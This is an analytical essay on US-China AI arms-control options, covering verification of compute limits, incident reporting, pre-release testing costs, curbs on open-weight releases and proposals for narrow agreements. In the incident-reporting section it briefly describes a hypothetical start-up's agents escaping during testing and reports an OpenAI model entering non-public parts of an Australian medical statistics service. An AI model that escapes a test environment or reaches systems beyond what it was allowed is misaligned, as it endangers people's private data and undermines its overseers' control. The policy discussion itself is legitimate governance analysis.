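Inspectors could start work soon if governments let them in, but access has been contentious in past arms control talks. In early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The two sides gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

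War on the Rocks argues that AI worsens this conflict between inspection and secrecy. Better analysis helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also lets them work out more secrets from the same data, which gives the inspected country a reason to share less. Model weights are especially sensitive because a thief could use them at once, whereas a spy who saw a missile would still have to build one.

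China would also have to give independent evaluators a new kind of access. Technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during training. American law doesn't either. If both countries created such a role at home, each would at least have people who knew what a normal training run looked like, though neither government would automatically trust the other's evaluators.

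Relying on whistle-blowers requires less new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project could involve fewer people, but each one could expose it. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reports and regular private meetings between employees and inspectors. But an employee in either country who revealed a secret government project to foreigners would risk prison. Automation also weakens this method over time, because a laboratory that uses AI to build AI needs fewer people who might talk.

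Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival country without its permission, and they may notice violations that inspectors miss. But their evidence is harder to use, because publishing it can reveal a source. A government that cannot publish its evidence will struggle to convince other countries that its rival cheated first.

### What negotiators could verify today

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built monitoring equipment in data centres and a shared facility that both sides trusted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Washington to speed up research on verification so that it is available if the government needs it.

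*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author says he is not an expert, reports that verification tools were still not ready to deploy at the start of December 2026. It concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is easy to check that a data centre is switched off, but closing it would also cut off the customers whose payments keep Moonshot and Anthropic in business. The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it means that no check is possible, but it is still largely true for a limit that allows normal commercial use to continue.

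### Where better tools may not be enough

Chinese-made chips weaken any verification system that depends on foreign suppliers. Inspectors would need access to factories in China as well as to TSMC, and to the equipment those factories use. China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Security features on the chips would be of limited use between rivals, because Washington would not trust the data from a Huawei chip, and Beijing has the same doubts about American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for China, though Nvidia denied there were any. Jointly designed sensors would work better, provided Huawei revealed enough about its chips for inspectors to recognise normal behaviour.

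Monitoring rented compute would involve other countries, because a Chinese developer could split its work among data centres in several of them, keeping each share too small to attract attention. The operators know who pays them, but the payer may be a shell company. Since American chips require licences, Washington can ask these operators for information that Beijing cannot easily get. Beijing would want similar information about American companies' data centres abroad, and the host governments would have to agree to share information with both sides.

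Every compute limit weakens as algorithms become more efficient. If the chips needed for a given capability halved each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years and about 6,000 in four, below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. They could also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such restrictions and acknowledges that its findings might help people evade them. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

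Distillation can get round a compute limit, because the extra training may need few chips. One proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison tries to close this gap by capping new training runs at 10^24 operations and further training of an existing model at 10^23. The lower limit would be harder to police. A company whose model is being copied may notice millions of strange requests, as Anthropic did, but if a developer distils its own secret model, no outsider receives any requests.

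Finally, nobody can verify that all copies of a model are gone. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Inspectors could watch a company delete its official copy and never learn that another exists. The repeated game also assumes that a government can respond usefully once it discovers a breach. After a dangerous open release there may be no useful response, because punishing the developer does not make the model less dangerous.

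## Which limits could survive commercial pressure

A limit that inspectors could check may still fail because companies lobby against it or find ways around it. How hard they try depends on how much the limit costs them and whether it costs their rivals as much. A hypothetical case helps compare the five levels of restraint. A Chinese start-up about the size of Moonshot is a month away from publishing the weights of a new model. In internal tests, the model has proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

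| Level | Main cost to the start-up | Who loses most | Does a common rule remove the competitive loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of views | Almost none | Nobody | There is none to remove |
| 2. Incident notification | Embarrassment, some secrets | Companies with many foreign customers | Mostly, if reports stay confidential |
| 3. Shared testing standards | Weeks of delay, testing bills | Small developers | Yes for the delay, no for the bills |
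| 4. Conditions on release | Foreign users, if it may not publish the weights | Start-ups that rely on open weights | Only among companies that publish weights |
| 5. Limits on training | The next product and the growth investors paid for | Start-ups with no other business | Only if everyone believes that rivals comply |

### Talking and reporting

The first level would take the start-up's engineers a few days at most. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of information about new threats and of ways to detect dangerous abilities. American companies have more to give away, because research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, but a better test for dangerous abilities doesn't help a competitor sell more subscriptions.

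Notification costs the start-up more. Suppose its agents escape during a final test and enter a foreign health database. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian medical statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the start-up reported its own incident and the report became public, it might lose foreign customers just before its launch. But investors may tolerate such incidents, as OpenAI's high valuation after the Hugging Face attack suggests.

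Requiring every company to report incidents would keep an honest one from looking more dangerous than rivals that would otherwise stay silent. But the requirement would not protect the start-up's secrets. Its report would go through Chinese officials to the US government, which accuses Chinese companies of distillation, and the technical details might reveal how the start-up trained its model. Paul Triolo told VOA that an incident channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

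A reporting duty demands little of developers of open-weight models, partly because attackers can run a released model on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. According to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. By contrast, Khalid (2026) notes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that Anthropic itself caught a suspected Chinese state-linked group that used Claude against about 30 organisations. A reporting duty would therefore miss many attacks with open models unless it covered cloud hosts, security companies and victims as well as developers.

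### The price of waiting for a test

Moonshot's sales give a rough estimate of the cost of delaying a model release. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $300 million in June, before Kimi K3, to $1 billion by the autumn. If K3 caused the whole increase, each week of delay would have cost about $13 million in sales, or about $3.5 million in gross profit at Zhipu's gross margin of 26%. A delay of 30 days, the longest period of government access in the American order of June, would have cost Moonshot about $58 million in sales, or $15 million in gross profit.

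This figure is probably too high, because revenue took months to reach its new level. It is also small beside the $3.5 billion that Moonshot raised around the launch. The greater danger for Moonshot is that a rival releases a better model during those 30 days and takes its customers and investors. A rule that made every developer wait would remove most of that danger.

China's content rules offer some evidence that companies can tolerate a common test. Under a standard that took effect in November 2025, at least 96% of the training material that developers check must count as safe, and a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the prompts designed to provoke forbidden answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 24.KG. Chinese companies must pass before they launch a public chatbot, and they still released models faster in 2026 than before. But testing for cyber or biological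 dangers would take more skill and compute, and the content rules never required a company to show its model to a foreign government.

Testing fees would burden small companies more than large ones, even if every company had to wait equally long. A hypothetical $10 million bill would be 7% of Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026, but only about 2% of what Alibaba promised in holiday subsidies. Large companies can also influence the test itself. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the content standard, according to the same report. A public laboratory that tested small developers' models for free would reduce large companies' advantage.

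Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle to shared testing for the start-up than for Anthropic. The start-up plans to publish its weights anyway, so a tester who sees them a month early learns little that will not soon be public. A company with a closed model would have to show outsiders its most valuable property, so American companies may resist shared testing more than Chinese ones.

Testing before release could be the next subject for the talks. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin on 24 November that incident notification helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent had put pre-release checks on the American agenda for November, EconoTimes reported, but China's public summary did not mention them.

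### Releasing dangerous weights

Several Chinese companies have recently faced a decision much like the start-up's. Beijing proposed its ban on exporting some attack tools in October. By November, Ding and Anderson report, Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. Zhipu had already delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, first warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

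This is the best evidence so far that a condition on release can survive commercial pressure, because the companies changed their products while the rule was still a draft. But Ding and Anderson give no figures for the cost or for how much ability the companies removed. Beijing may also care more about keeping a strategic asset than about safety. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, said Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as assets that need tighter export controls.

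Alibaba's choice is weaker evidence than Tencent's or Moonshot's because the company had already kept a flagship model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. The newsletter suggested watching for two signs of official pressure: developers that stop publishing their best models, and open models with government-required limits. Alibaba fits the first sign, though its motive may have been commercial. Tencent and Moonshot come close to the second, although the government had not yet required anything.

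Reducing the model's offensive abilities would be the start-up's cheapest option, because few honest customers pay for attack tools and the company could keep most of the coding ability that sells subscriptions. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, called leaving attack material out of the training data "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not a perfect one. Finding flaws takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. Anyone who downloads the weights can also restore some of the removed abilities with further training.

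Withholding the weights would protect the public better, but the start-up would lose much more. Developers in other countries now build on Chinese open-weight models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten used DeepSeek V3 and money from a Japanese government programme to build what was then Japan's largest model, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion uses Qwen. Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026). The start-up would lose users like these, though many of them pay it nothing.

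In return, the company could keep revenue that now goes to other companies hosting its models. But it would need enough compute to serve those customers itself, and Moonshot ran short within two days of launching K3. Alibaba would be much better able to do this because it has its own cloud business.

A common ban on publishing dangerous weights would put Chinese open-weight developers on equal terms with one another, but not with Anthropic or OpenAI, which already keep their best models closed. The American companies might even gain, since Anthropic would feel less pressure to cut its prices if fewer companies could host cheap Chinese models. In September, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro and Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

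The start-up might accept the ban if it could still sell access to the model. According to The Straits Times, China's draft export rules allow this, and a company that installs a restricted model on its own servers abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. Washington could make the bargain more attractive by letting Chinese companies sell hosted access to tested models in the United States, but its recent decisions have been more restrictive.

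The rule's details would also affect how easily companies could avoid it. ChinaTalk notes that a developer chooses how many parameters a model has, so it could build one just below China's proposed threshold of 2 trillion parameters. A test of what the model can do would be harder to evade. Classification is another problem, because the draft has separate rules for tools that generate malicious code and tools that find flaws, and the start-up's general-purpose model might fit both descriptions. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to look at a product's actual functions and intended use, not just its name.

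Restricting open releases would also be politically difficult for Beijing, since Xi spoke in July of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Other parts of the state have been more cautious. The planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that Beijing is making clear it could cut off open releases, though it is not doing so now.

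### Giving up the next model

A limit on training could cost Moonshot hundreds or thousands of times more than a month's delay. Investors valued the start-up at about 50 times its annualised revenue because they expected it to keep growing. If a long freeze on training cut its valuation to 10 times revenue, Moonshot would lose $40 billion of its $50 billion value. The 10-times figure is invented, but it isn't extreme. Moonshot would save most of its research spending, as Zhipu and MiniMax would, but its founders and investors would still have strong reasons to fight the limit.

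The effect on the start-up depends greatly on where governments set the ceiling. A ceiling at 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, would not restrict the start-up at first and would probably stop American developers sooner. A freeze at each country's present level would restrict the start-up immediately and preserve the American lead.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that slows both countries. Their proposal takes Chinese interests seriously, but the threat may not work. Khalid concludes from Beijing's resistance to H200 orders that it will pay "real money" to protect its self-reliance. A deal that depends on trade threats could also collapse in the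 next tariff dispute, as cooperation on fentanyl did when the two countries clashed over Taiwan.

Limits on automated AI research would be the easiest to break without detection. Suppose the start-up may use its new model to serve customers but must wait 90 days before using it to build the next one. An engineer breaking this rule would look much like one using a coding assistant for ordinary work. A common rule removes the competitive loss from complying only if companies believe their rivals obey it too. Because violations would be so hard to detect, the start-up would suspect its rivals of cheating, and that suspicion alone could persuade it to cheat as well.

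### What could make caution pay

Commercial pressure doesn't always favour speed. The table lists some forces that could make restraint more attractive and how much evidence there is for each.

| Force | Observed so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers and regulators | Wide use of Chinese models despite weak safeguards | That buyers will insist on safety tests |
| Government procurement | US civilian agencies exclude DeepSeek | That passing a test will win contracts |
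| Liability | Attacks linked to a named model | That courts will make its developer pay |
| Fear of a crackdown | Changes to models after a draft export ban | That a serious incident would bring harsher rules |
| Barriers to entry | Large companies help to write standards | That they lobby for strict ones |

Foreign customers have so far done little to reward safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that independent tests found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak than American ones, yet developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek. Price and convenience seem to matter more. A bank or hospital may be stricter than an individual programmer, and foreign regulators could require tests of any model that such institutions use, but such demands would have to become common before they changed a Chinese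 start-up's plans.

Government procurement already puts pressure on Chinese AI companies, but it does not reward caution. Global Times reported that in late October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, citing supply-chain, data-security and other risks. Because the order names the company, DeepSeek cannot regain the business just by passing a biological or cyber test. Japan may have more useful leverage because it funds national models that are built on Chinese weights. It could refuse to fund any project whose base model had not passed an agreed test.

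Liability is an even less certain limit. CrowdStrike's findings suggest that investigators can sometimes link an attack to a particular model. A court would then have to decide whether to blame the developer, the company that hosted the model or the hacker who modified it. If courts held developers responsible, the start-up's insurers and investors might demand tests before release, but if courts blamed only the hacker, publishing the weights would still cost the start-up little.

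Fear of the state gives companies a stronger reason to accept limits. Loke and Casper expect that a serious incident with an open model would cause a public backlash in both countries and threaten open releases altogether. No such incident has yet led to a crackdown on Chinese AI, so their forecast is untested. But Beijing acted quickly against Ant and Didi, and some companies changed their models after October without waiting for the final rule. A developer that helps write a moderate rule now may avoid a much stricter one after a disaster.

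Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The Commerce Ministry discussed limits on advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to a Reuters report that Transpacifica analysed. At the time, Alibaba's and ByteDance's top products were closed, so a limit on open weights would have hurt Zhipu more. There is no public evidence that Alibaba or ByteDance argued for such a limit. If they did, Beijing would gain powerful allies for restraint, but the resulting rule might protect those companies more than the public.

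Competition could also make limits on releasing weights harder to maintain. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes protecting American laboratories from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would be a condition on release, but the regular supply of American models would increase the commercial pressure on Chinese start-ups to release their own weights.

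### Proposals for a narrow agreement

Most published proposals stay at the first three levels. Under the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "AI safety in parallel", each government would use what it learns from the other to improve safety at home, and the two would not need identical rules. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, wants a permanent body that meets every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, with working groups between sessions. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with the help of OpenAI's Astra, would cover dangers that neither country can handle alone, including biological catastrophe and AI incidents. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow it.

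The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also calls for the governments to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss the speed of development. Khalid wants them to agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and what to do when an AI system acts without either government's orders. He also wants both governments to write rules on what AI companies must detect, log and report, which would require more of companies than a promise between governments.

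Loke and Casper's plan would affect the start-up most directly. They propose a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by leading developers, that could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They chose open-weight models because these are easy to check and both governments say they want open models to succeed. The standards could prevent a dangerous release only if the start-up had to submit its model before publication and its government had the power to block it.

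The two sides may also want different things from such a group. In May, Bessent said he wanted "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Open-weight release gives everyone access, including criminals. Chinese officials could agree with Bessent's aim and still suspect that Washington wanted to weaken their industry's main way of reaching foreign users.

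With a narrow agenda, the two governments could still send the wrong people to the talks. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Even a good standard for the start-up's model will not be adopted if the people who understand it and the people who can approve it are in different delegations.

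### Do small steps lead anywhere?

Supporters of modest agreements think these agreements build habits and institutions that stronger limits will need. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for about five years, through two American presidencies and a pandemic, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. George Chen told Ng that starting with something relatively easy can build trust, but his easy example was farm trade, and he considers AI much harder.

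A regulator that had handled companies' incident reports for several years would be much better prepared to decide whether the start-up may publish its weights, and this practical benefit does not depend on trust. China's missile export controls developed in a similar way, from promises into laws.

Critics reply that a weak agreement can make AI look controlled while companies keep building more dangerous systems. Asia Society warns that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and act on the results. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a call that the Chinese military did not put through, and the 2015 hacking pledge, which failed partly because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. It still recommends starting with the subjects where progress is easiest. An earlier Brookings paper, *A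 roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, warned of "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

The time that talks could take also strengthens the critics' case. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts its author telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." AI companies would release many generations of models in a decade. Meanwhile, leaders who can cite the talks as action on AI may feel less pressure to pass laws.

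Neither side of this debate has much direct evidence. The Geneva meeting did not lead to regular official talks, since the governments let them lapse for two years. But the September agreement has not visibly made anyone complacent. Amodei called for a federal law two months later, and Chinese companies reduced their models' cyber abilities without waiting for the talks to produce a rule. The critics' case is strongest against meetings that produce only a date for the next one. It is much weaker against a reporting law or a testing laboratory, because either would still be useful at home if the other government stopped communicating.
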